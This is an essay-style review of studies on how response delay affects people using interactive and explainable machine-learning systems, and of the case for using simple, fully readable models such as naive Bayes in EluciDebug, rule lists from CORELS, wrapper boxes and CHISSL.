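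The limits roughly match the time scales of human action that Liu and Heer (2014) summarise in *The Effects of Interactive Latency on Exploratory Visual Analysis*. Recognising a pattern takes about 0.1 seconds, clicking a link about 1 second, and editing a line of text or choosing a chess move about 10 seconds.

These limits are rules of thumb, and a delay of 1.1 or 11 seconds is not abruptly worse than one of 1 or 10. Battle and colleagues point out that the experiments behind the 0.1-second limit mostly tested simple actions, such as clicking on a menu. A textbook by Shneiderman and Plaisant allows 8 to 12 seconds for complex tasks but does not define "complex". Judging an explanation and deciding how to correct it takes more thought than clicking on a menu, so users may tolerate a wait of several seconds.

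### An extra half-second

Liu and Heer tested how a small delay affects people exploring data. They gave 16 people with data analysis experience two large datasets, one of check-ins on a location-sharing service and one of US flights, each shown as a set of linked charts. Participants explored one dataset at the system's normal speed and the other with 500 milliseconds added to each of four operations. They had up to 30 minutes for each dataset and said aloud what they found.

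| Operation | Normal response time | With the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Brushing (moving the mouse over a bar to highlight matching data in other charts) | 20 ms | 520 ms |
| Selecting | 20 ms | 520 ms |
| Panning | 100 ms | 600 ms |
| Zooming | 1,000 ms | 1,500 ms |

With the delay, people moved the mouse less, brushed less often and saw less of the data. They also made observations, generalisations and hypotheses at a lower rate. But they tried to zoom and pan about as often as they did without the delay. The delay made zooming take 50% longer, while brushing took 26 times as long and no longer looked like a continuous animation. People mainly missed findings that depended on several charts, which they make by brushing.

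Data coverage fell partly because the program discarded a waiting request whenever the user made a new one of the same kind. This kept the slow version usable, but people saw fewer results than they asked for.

Liu and Heer also report that people who started with the delay made fewer observations and generalisations in their later session at normal speed. This evidence is weaker than it seems. Everyone had one session of each kind, so the test effectively compares the eight people who started with the delay with the eight who finished with it. The two groups may simply have differed in how much they said.

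Six of the 16 participants reported no difference in speed between the sessions, and 15 thought the delay had not influenced them. Asking users whether they mind a delay is therefore a poor way to find out how it affects them.

Asking for an explanation of one email resembles zooming, because the user makes a single request and expects a short pause. A half-second delay would probably do little harm. But some interfaces, such as EluciDebug, let users adjust the weight of a word. If the explanation is supposed to change while the user drags a slider, the task is closer to brushing, and the same delay could discourage people from trying out corrections.

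### Showing a rough answer first

A program that needs several seconds for an accurate result can show an approximate one immediately and refine it. *How Progressive Visualizations Affect Exploratory Analysis* (Zgraggen, Galakatos and colleagues, 2017) compared this approach with two others. In the study, 24 students each explored three datasets for up to 12 minutes, using a different display for each one. The instant display showed the finished chart almost at once. The blocking display showed a loading animation for 6 or 12 seconds and then the finished chart. The progressive display took just as long to finish, but it quickly showed a first estimate, with margins of error, and updated it as it processed more data.

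| Average per minute | Instant | Progressive | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings reported | 1.48 | 1.36 | 1.07 |
| Share of all possible charts viewed | 1.55% | 1.31% | 0.85% |
| Brushes | 4.64 | 2.11 | 1.19 |

The blocking display was significantly worse than the other two on all three measures. The instant and progressive displays differed significantly only in brushing. With so few participants, the study could have missed a small advantage for instant results, but most of the harm evidently came from having nothing to look at.

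Zgraggen and colleagues did not check whether participants' findings were correct. People with the progressive display often moved on before a chart was complete, so some of their findings may have been based on estimates that later changed. Others held back when they saw large margins of error.

An explainer that samples feature orders could work the same way. With 30 features and one millisecond per model output, nine orders take about a quarter of a second. Using 900 orders takes about 26 seconds and reduces the typical error to a tenth of what it is with nine. The user could see rough scores with their margins of error right away and decide how long to wait. This weakens the last step of the computational argument, that systems must choose between a late explanation and a less faithful one.

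Early estimates are riskier in interactive machine learning than in data exploration. Someone who misreads an unfinished chart can look again, but looking again doesn't undo a correction they made to a model because of an unfinished explanation. A designer could label the ranking of two features as provisional until the difference between them is clearly larger than the margin of error.

### Delay in easy and hard tasks

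Battle and colleagues found that the effect of a delay can depend on the task. They asked people recruited online to find a picture of a dinosaur in a grid of 400 pictures, almost all of them birds. Participants could see only about 1% of the grid at a time and moved around by dragging. They did not know that the grid contained two dinosaurs. Pictures on the way to one dinosaur loaded immediately, while those on the way to the other took up to 0, 2.5, 7, 10 or 14 seconds, depending on the participant's group. If people avoided delay, they should have found the dinosaur on the faster route first.

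In the first version, people received no hints. In the second, they knew which half of the grid to search. Delay had no significant effect in either version on which dinosaur they found first. In the third and easiest version, they knew that the dinosaur was directly to their left or right. With no delay, 10 of 21 people found the nominally fast dinosaur first, compared with 19 of 20 with a maximum delay of 14 seconds.

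The results for the harder versions are weak evidence that delay made no difference. Each group had only about 20 people, and even without hints, the share who found the fast dinosaur first was higher with the longest delay (16 of 21) than with none (11 of 19). The effect in the easy version is also uncertain, because when Battle and colleagues repeated that version with delays spread evenly between 0 and 14 seconds, the relationship was weaker and not statistically significant.

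People could also keep moving while the pictures loaded, so they never had to stop and wait. The study therefore shows whether people avoid slow areas, but not what happens when they can't.

If easy tasks are more sensitive to delay, waiting would matter most when the user only has to glance at an explanation and confirm it. Someone who has to work out whether to correct the sender or the link may hardly notice a two-second delay. This extrapolates from a picture search, but Battle and colleagues cite earlier research in which people similarly tolerated much longer response times during demanding design work.

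### People slow down with the system

A delay can affect people beyond the time it adds. Olguín Muñoz, Klatzky and colleagues (2020) studied an assistant that guides people through a task step by step in *Impact of delayed response on Wearable Cognitive Assistance*. In their laboratory version, a camera filmed 40 students adding or removing Lego bricks, and a screen showed the next instruction once the program recognised that a step was complete. The researchers delayed this response by up to 3 seconds, keeping the delay constant for 4, 8 or 12 steps before changing it without warning.

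Olguín Muñoz and colleagues measured how long people took to carry out an instruction after it appeared, not counting the wait itself. People were 12% slower with a delay of 1.65 seconds than with no added delay, and 26% slower with a delay of 3 seconds. With no added delay, they completed the last four steps of a 12-step sequence 36% faster than the first four, but with the longest delay this gain almost disappeared.

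The slowing continued after the added delay dropped to zero. Over the next four steps, people who had just experienced a long delay took longer than those who had experienced a short one. The researchers did not test whether the effect lasted beyond those four steps.

The students made no errors, and their heart rate and skin conductance did not change systematically with the delay. Olguín Muñoz and colleagues therefore doubt that stress or exhaustion caused the slowing. They suggest that quick responses let people turn a series of steps into a routine, while delays force them to attend to each step separately.

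Bogon, Hößl and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Integration of Delays*, found that people also slow down when they anticipate a delay. Their 50 participants played a shooting game in which a target appeared on the left or the right. On one side, the target vanished as soon as the player hit it, while on the other it vanished 0.6 seconds later. The researchers timed how long people took to hit each target, so the measurement ended before the delay began.

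In the first quarter of the game, people took 19 milliseconds longer to hit the delayed targets, which was not a significant difference. By the last quarter, the gap was 81 milliseconds. People became faster on both sides with practice but improved less on the side with the delay. This effect arises only when delays are repeated and predictable, because a person who encounters a delay once cannot anticipate it.

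The slowdown is small, since 81 milliseconds is about a seventh of the delay. It would be hard to detect in someone who spends ten seconds studying an explanation. The slowdown in the Lego study was larger, and that task is closer to interactive machine learning because the user acts, waits for the program to respond and then acts again. But adding a brick takes little thought, so it is unclear whether people would slow down as much when deciding how to correct a model.

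### When a slower answer seems better

Delay can also change what people think of an answer. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people completed three tasks with the help of a language model. Some did creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and others gave advice, for example to a friend considering a career change. The model began to answer after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group, and the text then appeared at the same speed for everyone.

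The delay had no significant effect on how many requests people made, how often they copied the answers or how much workload they reported. It did affect how they rated the answers. On a seven-point scale, they rated thoughtfulness at 5.76 after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20 seconds. They also found the 2-second answers less useful than the 9-second ones (6.19 and 6.44). The paper's abstract also describes the 2-second answers as less useful than the 20-second ones, but that difference was not significant.

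All the answers came from the same model, so the higher ratings for slower answers did not reflect better quality. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the model was thinking or processing, while only 7% described it as frustrating, worrying or disruptive. But the ratings differed by about a third of a point or less, and people's trust in the information did not change significantly.

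A participant in the study by Zgraggen and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about charts. This participant felt more confident in the slow display because there was "lots of data behind it", although all three displays used the same amount of data.

This is a particular danger for explanations because users cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. If people take waiting time as evidence of care, they may think a slow explanation is more faithful than it is. They might trust slow conditional SHAP scores that wrongly identify "invoice" as influential, and dismiss the almost instant exact scores for a decision tree as superficial. Participants in these studies did not judge the faithfulness of explanations, so the size of this effect is unknown.

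### Delays meant to make people think

Some designers add delays, which researchers call positive friction, so that people consider a system's advice before accepting it. Tan and colleagues cite studies in which well-framed delays helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice and rely less on AI. But they cite one of the same studies as evidence that people judge slower advice to be more accurate, so a delay meant to encourage scrutiny can also make the advice seem more trustworthy.

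What people do during the pause probably matters. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, only five people, all in the 9-second group, described using the time productively, for example to reread the instructions or plan their next request. Tan and colleagues suggest giving people a question to think about while they wait, such as what they expect the answer to include.

In interactive machine learning, the program could ask for the user's own label before it shows the prediction and the explanation. This might reduce the anchoring on the model's answer that Ghai et al. observed. The program could compute the explanation while the user chooses a label, so the user would have something useful to do during the delay.

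A delay after each action can also make people plan more. Liu and Heer describe experiments by O'Hara and Payne with a sliding-tile puzzle. A four-second pause after each move led people to move the tiles less and work out more of the puzzle in their heads. People also planned further ahead and solved the puzzle in fewer moves when they had to type a command to move a tile instead of pressing a key.

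Planning of this kind has drawbacks as well as benefits when someone is training a model. A few participants in Tan and colleagues' study responded to the delays by putting more into each request. Users who wait after every correction might similarly save up several and submit them together. They would then no longer know what each correction did, which is the benefit of small, rapid updates.

Deliberate delay also raises an ethical problem, since users cannot check how long a program needed. Tan and colleagues warn that a pause can look like careful thought and lead people to overestimate a system. They recommend telling users when a delay is intentional or letting them control it.

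### When computing time becomes waiting time

After each correction in CAIPI, the program has to refit the model and then compute an explanation of the next prediction. The user experiences both steps as a single pause. They cannot find out what the correction achieved until the model is refitted. The program could then show them the next prediction immediately, but they would still have to wait for the reasons behind it.

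Most advice about speed in interactive machine learning concerns the model. In *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning*, Dudley and Kristensson (2018) quote a hypothesis by Fails and Olsen, who created the image-labelling system Crayons, that very fast training matters more than an algorithm's ability to generalise well. Under this hypothesis, users will keep correcting a weak model until it is good enough. Dudley and Kristensson also warn that slow responses to user input may cause significant frustration, but they are discussing models that need many corrections before they change as the user wants, which is a different problem from a late explanation.

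Not everyone works in rapid cycles. Dudley and Kristensson describe a study by Kleinsmith and Gillies in which some people trained a model in only one or two rounds and preferred to put their effort into careful labelling. A slow update would affect these users little, because they would rarely wait for one.

Computing an explanation does not have to make the user wait. Zgraggen and colleagues describe systems that prepare likely results while the user studies the current one. This is difficult in standard CAIPI, because each correction changes the model and could make a prepared explanation out of date. It is easier in the batched version that Pesenti and her co-authors describe, where the user reviews a series of explanations before the model changes.

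Suppose a batch contains 20 emails and each explanation takes three seconds to compute. If the program computes each explanation when the user asks for it, the user waits 20 times, for a total of one minute. If it computes the next explanation while the user reviews the current email, and each review takes at least three seconds, the user waits only once, for the first explanation. The second step of the computational argument fails in this case, even though the total computation is the same.

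Preparation could not hide the 12 days that computing exact SHAP scores may take for a model with 30 features. It also would not help much when a decision is due within 200 milliseconds, as in the bank's fraud detector.

Batching also replaces many waits for an updated model with one. This may help, since people can do something else during a long break but not during a series of short ones. The experiments differ widely in how often people had to wait. In Tan and colleagues' study, people made an average of five or six requests in total, and even 20-second delays hardly changed their behaviour. The Lego study had 168 steps, and delays of under two seconds slowed people down. The number of delays may not explain these different results, because the tasks were also very different. Neither experiment compared one long delay with several short ones of the same total length. A disadvantage of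 batching is that users do not see the effect of each correction before making the next.

### Whether delay drives users away

The third step of the computational argument is that people give up, and the laboratory evidence for this is thin. Liu and Heer found that the delay had no significant effect on how long people explored the data. People also asked questions about the data at a similar rate, which suggests they remained interested. The students in the Lego study completed every step. Tan and colleagues' participants made about as many requests with a 20-second delay as with a 2-second one.

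But the participants had agreed to take part in a study, and many received money or course credit. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been more patient because the delays had no real consequences for them. Someone training an email filter at home can close the program if the wait is too long.

Evidence from ordinary use is more relevant, but it is mixed. Liu and Heer cite a report by Brutlag, who found that people made fewer Google searches when each one took about 300 milliseconds longer, and continued to search less for days after normal speed returned. They also cite a study of the online game Half-Life, whose players kept coming back even though more than 40% of them experienced delays of over 225 milliseconds. Players may have had a stronger reason to return than searchers, who can easily do without one more search. Someone who badly needs a working model might behave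 more like the players.

None of these studies delayed an explanation while people were correcting a model. The claim by Teso and colleagues that repeated delay estranges users therefore relies on inference from other kinds of system. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that repeated delays can make people work more slowly and explore less, sometimes without noticing.

A direct test would show everyone the same explanations after different delays while keeping the time for model updates constant. It would have to record the quality of people's corrections as well as their number, because someone who makes fewer corrections after a pause may be losing interest or thinking harder. It would also need to let people stop whenever they liked and to record who came back.

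## Using a model simple enough to explain in full

The cognitive and computational arguments both assume a model that is hard to explain. A designer could avoid both problems by choosing a model that is quick to explain and short enough to read in full, such as a few rules or a short list of weighted words. The user would then see the model itself rather than a simplification or approximation of it. Exact SHAP scores can be intractable to compute even for logistic regression, but a user who can read the weights does not need them. The weakness of this objection is that such a simple model may make worse predictions.

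### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people making decisions about matters such as bail or medical treatment should use models they can understand rather than black boxes with explanations attached. A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret.

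Rudin's first argument is that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". If an explanation completely matched what the model computes, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and users cannot tell which those are. Even an explanation that agreed with every prediction could rely on different features from the model. For example, a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record may never use race, but an explanation based on race could reproduce its predictions fairly well because all three are correlated.

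This argument works best against surrogate models, which are presented as covering everything the black box does. It does not apply to explanations that are incomplete but true, such as "the score would be 20 without the link" for the email filter.

The second argument concerns accuracy. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, particularly for structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a clear meaning. One example is a model that an algorithm called CORELS derived from Florida court data. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of these rules applies:

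- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The person has more than three prior offences.

The three-rule model had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors. But Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it might be easy to interpret if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that a secret model can be unnecessary, but it doesn't show that three rules can match the best complex model. Rudin cites better evidence for that in studies where standard machine learning methods predicted reoffending about as well as readable ones.

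Rudin also offers a reason to expect accurate simple models in many fields. Many different models often fit a limited dataset about equally well. If this set of models, called the Rashomon set, is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. If this reasoning is right, simple models should come closest to complex ones in accuracy when data are scarce, as they are at the start of interactive training.

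A readable model can also help people improve the data. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. But interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved performance significantly, partly by exposing false assumptions about how the data was generated.

Some models are too long to read but still give short, sound explanations. Rudin describes a lender whose model contains hundreds of rules, any one of which is enough to refuse a loan. The lender only has to show an applicant one rule that applied. A single rule is less useful to someone correcting the model, because deleting it will not change the decision if another rule also applies.

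### How closely simple models match complex ones

Critics doubt that simple models are accurate enough and that people can recognise a simple model. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) reports that many practitioners are reluctant to give up the accuracy of black boxes, and that interpretability is hard to define and even harder to measure. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes two studies. One covered 16 classification tasks in drug research and found that opaque models were more accurate than decision trees and rule lists, but the difference was limited. The other, on public policy, found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but supposedly interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain.

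Additive models, such as those for house prices in the COGAM study, can be readable in principle but not in practice. Some include a surface for each of several pairs of features, as well as a curve for each feature. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that these curves and surfaces are often too irregular for anyone to check against what they know about the subject. Koike's alternative allows only surfaces with a single smooth peak or valley, each for one pair of features.

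To predict whether a Titanic passenger survived, a version with three surfaces starts from −0.010 and adds one number from each surface. A positive total predicts survival. One passenger's numbers were 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097, giving a total of about −1.92, which corresponds to a 13% chance of survival. The −2.012 came from the surface for age and class, which lowers the total for adults in third class.

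On six datasets, a version with 15 surfaces was about as accurate as standard additive models without feature pairs, and approached the accuracy of those with pairs. It predicted bicycle rentals much better than the models without pairs, probably because the features in that dataset interact strongly. Even with this design, models with fewer surfaces were generally less accurate.

The choice of simple model matters too. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 real tabular datasets. Explainable boosting machines, a type of additive model, did best overall. In classification, most of the other methods performed similarly, but naive Bayes did poorly on most datasets. The study did not test black boxes, so its results cannot show how much accuracy any of these methods loses compared with them.

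*XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be interpretable. The network was more accurate than simpler readable models on nearly all the datasets tested. It matched the black boxes on two datasets and was less accurate than some of them on another. The simpler models were therefore less accurate on most of the datasets, but a partly simple design recovered much of the lost accuracy.

How much accuracy a simple model loses depends partly on the type and amount of data. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), deep neural networks generally do best where data are plentiful, while additive models remain competitive on tables, especially small ones. Images are harder because a rule about individual pixels means little to a person. Rudin describes networks that compare parts of a photograph, such as a bird's head or feathers, with parts of training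 photographs. They were about as accurate as the networks they were based on. A person can see which parts were compared, but the networks are far too large to read in full.

### Choosing a model to suit the explanation

EluciDebug, the email program built by Kulesza and colleagues, uses a simple model for interactive training. Its explanations follow three principles: be sound, be complete, but don't overwhelm. Avoiding overload can conflict with soundness and completeness. Presenting a neural network as a decision tree makes the explanation easier to follow but less sound, and showing only the top 10 of 10,000 features makes it less complete. Kulesza and colleagues suggest changing the model instead, by choosing one that needs little simplification or limiting the number of features it uses.

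They chose naive Bayes because it can respond to feedback immediately and has few parts to explain. To decide whether a message is about hockey or baseball, it uses the number of messages in each folder and the words in the message:

odds of hockey = (hockey messages / baseball messages) × Π [P(word | hockey) / P(word | baseball)]

P(word | hockey) is the probability of the word in hockey messages, and a word that appears twice counts twice. Suppose the folders are the same size and a message contains two words the classifier uses. One is twice as likely in hockey messages, and the other is three times as likely in baseball messages. The odds of hockey are 1 × 2 × 1/3 = 2/3, or a 40% probability. If the hockey folder held twice as many messages as the baseball folder, the odds would be 4/3 and the probability 57%.

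Each word multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the other words are, so users can consider the words one at a time. This also limits what the model can represent. Suppose the scores in the spam filter example are percentages. A naive Bayes model that gives 10% with neither warning sign and 20% with either one must give 36% with both, whereas the filter gives 90%. With a threshold of 50%, the naive Bayes model would let through emails with both signs, which are the only ones the filter catches.

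### Showing and editing the words

For each message, EluciDebug shows the words that influenced the prediction. A word's colour shows which topic it favours, and its size shows how strongly. Below the words, a chart compares the sizes of the two folders, and the program shows how it combined the two kinds of evidence. A separate panel lists every word the classifier can use, with a bar for its probability in each topic.

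Users can add or remove words in this panel and drag the bars up or down. The program estimates a word's probability from the number of times it has appeared in labelled messages on that topic, plus a small extra count. This extra count is normally 1 and prevents a new word from getting a probability of zero. Dragging a bar up increases the extra count.

Suppose a word has appeared once in the hockey messages and the user raises its extra count to 3. If the word has appeared nine times after more labelling, an extra 3 would have much less influence, so the program raises the extra count to 27 to keep the user's correction in proportion.

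After each action, arrows show which confidence levels rose or fell, and a grey background marks messages whose predicted topic changed. Users can undo any number of changes to the words, so they can reverse a correction that made the predictions worse.

Since users had to be able to see every word in the model, Kulesza and colleagues limited it to 50 words. In preliminary tests, accuracy did not improve as the number rose from 10 to 50, so the program started with the 10 words that best distinguished the topics.

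### What users did with the full explanation

In the trial, 77 people with little or no programming experience had 30 minutes to make the classifier as accurate as possible. It started with 1,185 unlabelled messages and five labelled ones on each topic. Forty people had the explanations and word controls, and 37 could only label messages.

People who saw explanations scored 52% higher on the mental-model test than people who didn't (15.8 out of 24 against 10.4). Most of the gap came from words that influenced the classifier but had no obvious connection to a topic. On those words, the group with explanations scored 6.8 out of 8, compared with 2.8 for the group without. The group with explanations could also see a list of important words during the test, so their scores partly reflect their ability to read an explanation, as well as what they had learned in the session.

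EluciDebug users rarely understood the role of folder size. On questions about it, they averaged 1.8 out of 8, which was not significantly better than the other group's 0.6, and most people in both groups got none right. The model used only two kinds of evidence and EluciDebug explained both, so users can fail to understand part of a model even when it is simple enough to explain in full.

Kulesza and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and falls when a classifier puts messages in the wrong folder or leaves them out of the right one. The group with explanations reached 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the other group. The researchers detected no difference in workload between the groups on the NASA-TLX questionnaire.

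The designers started the model with ten words, and the users expanded it to about 36. On average, they added 34.5 words and removed 8.2, including most of the original ten. These users could evidently manage well over ten words. The larger list may also explain part of their advantage in accuracy, because the other group's classifier always used ten words.

### The price of a short word list

When Kulesza and colleagues retrained the classifiers on every word in the labelled messages, the order of the two groups reversed.

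| | Labels only | Explanations and word controls |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| F1 with the words used in the session | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 with all words | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The left-hand column shows most clearly how much the short list lowered F1. With the same people, labels and type of model, F1 rose by 0.17 when the ten-word limit was removed. Preliminary tests had found no benefit from increasing the list to 50 words, so the gain may require a much longer list or many labelled messages. The right-hand column is less informative because the retraining used only the labels, not the users' changes to the words.

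The label-only group had supplied far more labels, so the gap between 0.94 and 0.87 does not show that explanations made the classifiers worse. When the researchers compared classifiers after equal numbers of actions, the label-only group was never ahead. But the word controls seemed to draw people away from labelling. Three people with the controls labelled no messages, while everyone in the other group labelled at least 56.

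The results also do not show that a complex type of model would have done better, since both versions used naive Bayes. The loss in performance came from using a short list of words rather than from using a simple formula. Nobody saw an explanation of the version with all the words, so the trial cannot show whether it would have overwhelmed people. Even then, for an individual message, the program would only have to show the words in that message and the folder sizes.

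Kulesza and colleagues conclude that a mixture of labels and word corrections may work best where labelling is quick. A designer could start with a short list and let it grow as the user adds labels. This would delay the conflict between accuracy and brevity until the user had some experience with the model.

### A simple model on top of a neural network

Su and colleagues' wrapper box method uses a neural network for the part of the task that simple models do badly. The network learns to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers. A simple model then makes the prediction from those numbers, for example by taking a vote among the most similar training examples. The designer can choose how many examples vote and how many the user sees.

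| Examples that decide the prediction | Examples shown | What the designer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| All relevant ones | All that voted | Brevity |
| All relevant ones | Some that voted | Faithfulness |
| Fewer | All that voted | Possibly some accuracy |

Like EluciDebug, the last option shortens the model instead of hiding part of it. Su and colleagues tested wrapper boxes with three networks on two tasks: recognising toxic statements and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Voting among similar examples raised or lowered accuracy by less than 1%.

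Another version reduced the training set to two or three points, each the centre of a cluster of examples, and gave every text the label of the nearest centre. Its accuracy fell by at most 2.8%. But each centre is a list of numbers that people can't interpret, so an explanation has to show the examples in the cluster, and there may be thousands of them. The model with the simplest prediction rule therefore does not have the shortest explanation.

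Su and colleagues calculated how many training examples someone would have to remove to change a prediction about a toxic statement. The median was 211 with voting and 6,377 with clusters, the latter being most of the training set. A user could therefore understand which examples were responsible for a prediction and still be unable to change it by correcting a few of them.

The explanations are also faithful only to the simple model. They show which training examples determined the label but not why the network treated them as similar. Suppose a wrapper box labels a photograph "wolf" because the five most similar training photographs show wolves, all standing on snow. The user may assume that the animals' shape made the photographs similar when it was the snow. The explanation is sound, but it leaves out the fault the user needs to correct. Su and colleagues did not test whether people understand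 these explanations.

### Keeping training fast enough for interaction

A model that needs no separate explainer can still make users wait if it takes a long time to train. Finding the best short model is often a hard search problem. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises:

share of training examples misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take too long, so CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute. That is fast for a model a court might use for years, but slow if the user has to wait after every correction.

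Billa and colleagues call this kind of drawback an "interpretability tax". In their comparison, a method that searches for the best small decision tree took about 100 times as long to train as the ordinary method, but its trees were smaller and about as accurate. Koike trained each model ten times from different random starting points and kept the best. Choosing a simple model can therefore move the delay from explanation to training, which an interactive system repeats after each correction. EluciDebug largely avoids this delay because its naive Bayes model only has to update its counts.

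Arendt, Saldanha and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Rapid Interactive Machine Learning*, designed a classifier called CHISSL to respond within 100 milliseconds of each user action. Before the session, a program merges similar items step by step into a tree. When the user drags an item into a group, every unlabelled item takes the label of the nearest labelled item, measured along the tree's branches. Updating the labels took under 2 milliseconds for 45,000 items. On a dataset of 7,195 items, CHISSL took about 0.03 seconds, compared with 92 seconds for a standard method that also learns from unlabelled items.

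CHISSL's speed did not consistently reduce its accuracy. With up to 100 labels, it was more accurate than the standard method on some datasets, including one of spoken letters, but less accurate on messages from internet newsgroups.

In a study with 25 students, Arendt and colleagues compared CHISSL with an interface that chose each item for the user to label. They report in the abstract that people did better with CHISSL, but the detailed results are mixed. With CHISSL, the program's final labels were more accurate for photographs and less accurate for newsgroup messages, while the result for housing data depended on the measure of accuracy. Both interfaces used the same fast classifier, so the study tested the benefit of letting people choose what to label, not of speed.

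Some participants complained that the display changed "too fast". Arendt and colleagues took this to mean that people could not follow all the effects of a label, and later added markers showing which items had joined or left each group. An immediate response seems to be of little help to users if they cannot see what it changed.

CHISSL deliberately hides its algorithm from users, although its rule is simple. It could explain a label by showing the labelled item that determined it, which would be faithful, short and almost instant. But like a wrapper box, it would not explain why the two items were close together. Users also could not correct how close the items were, because the program builds the tree before the session begins. Arendt and colleagues found that when the tree was poor, most items tended to end up in one huge group, and dragging some of them out had little effect on the rest.
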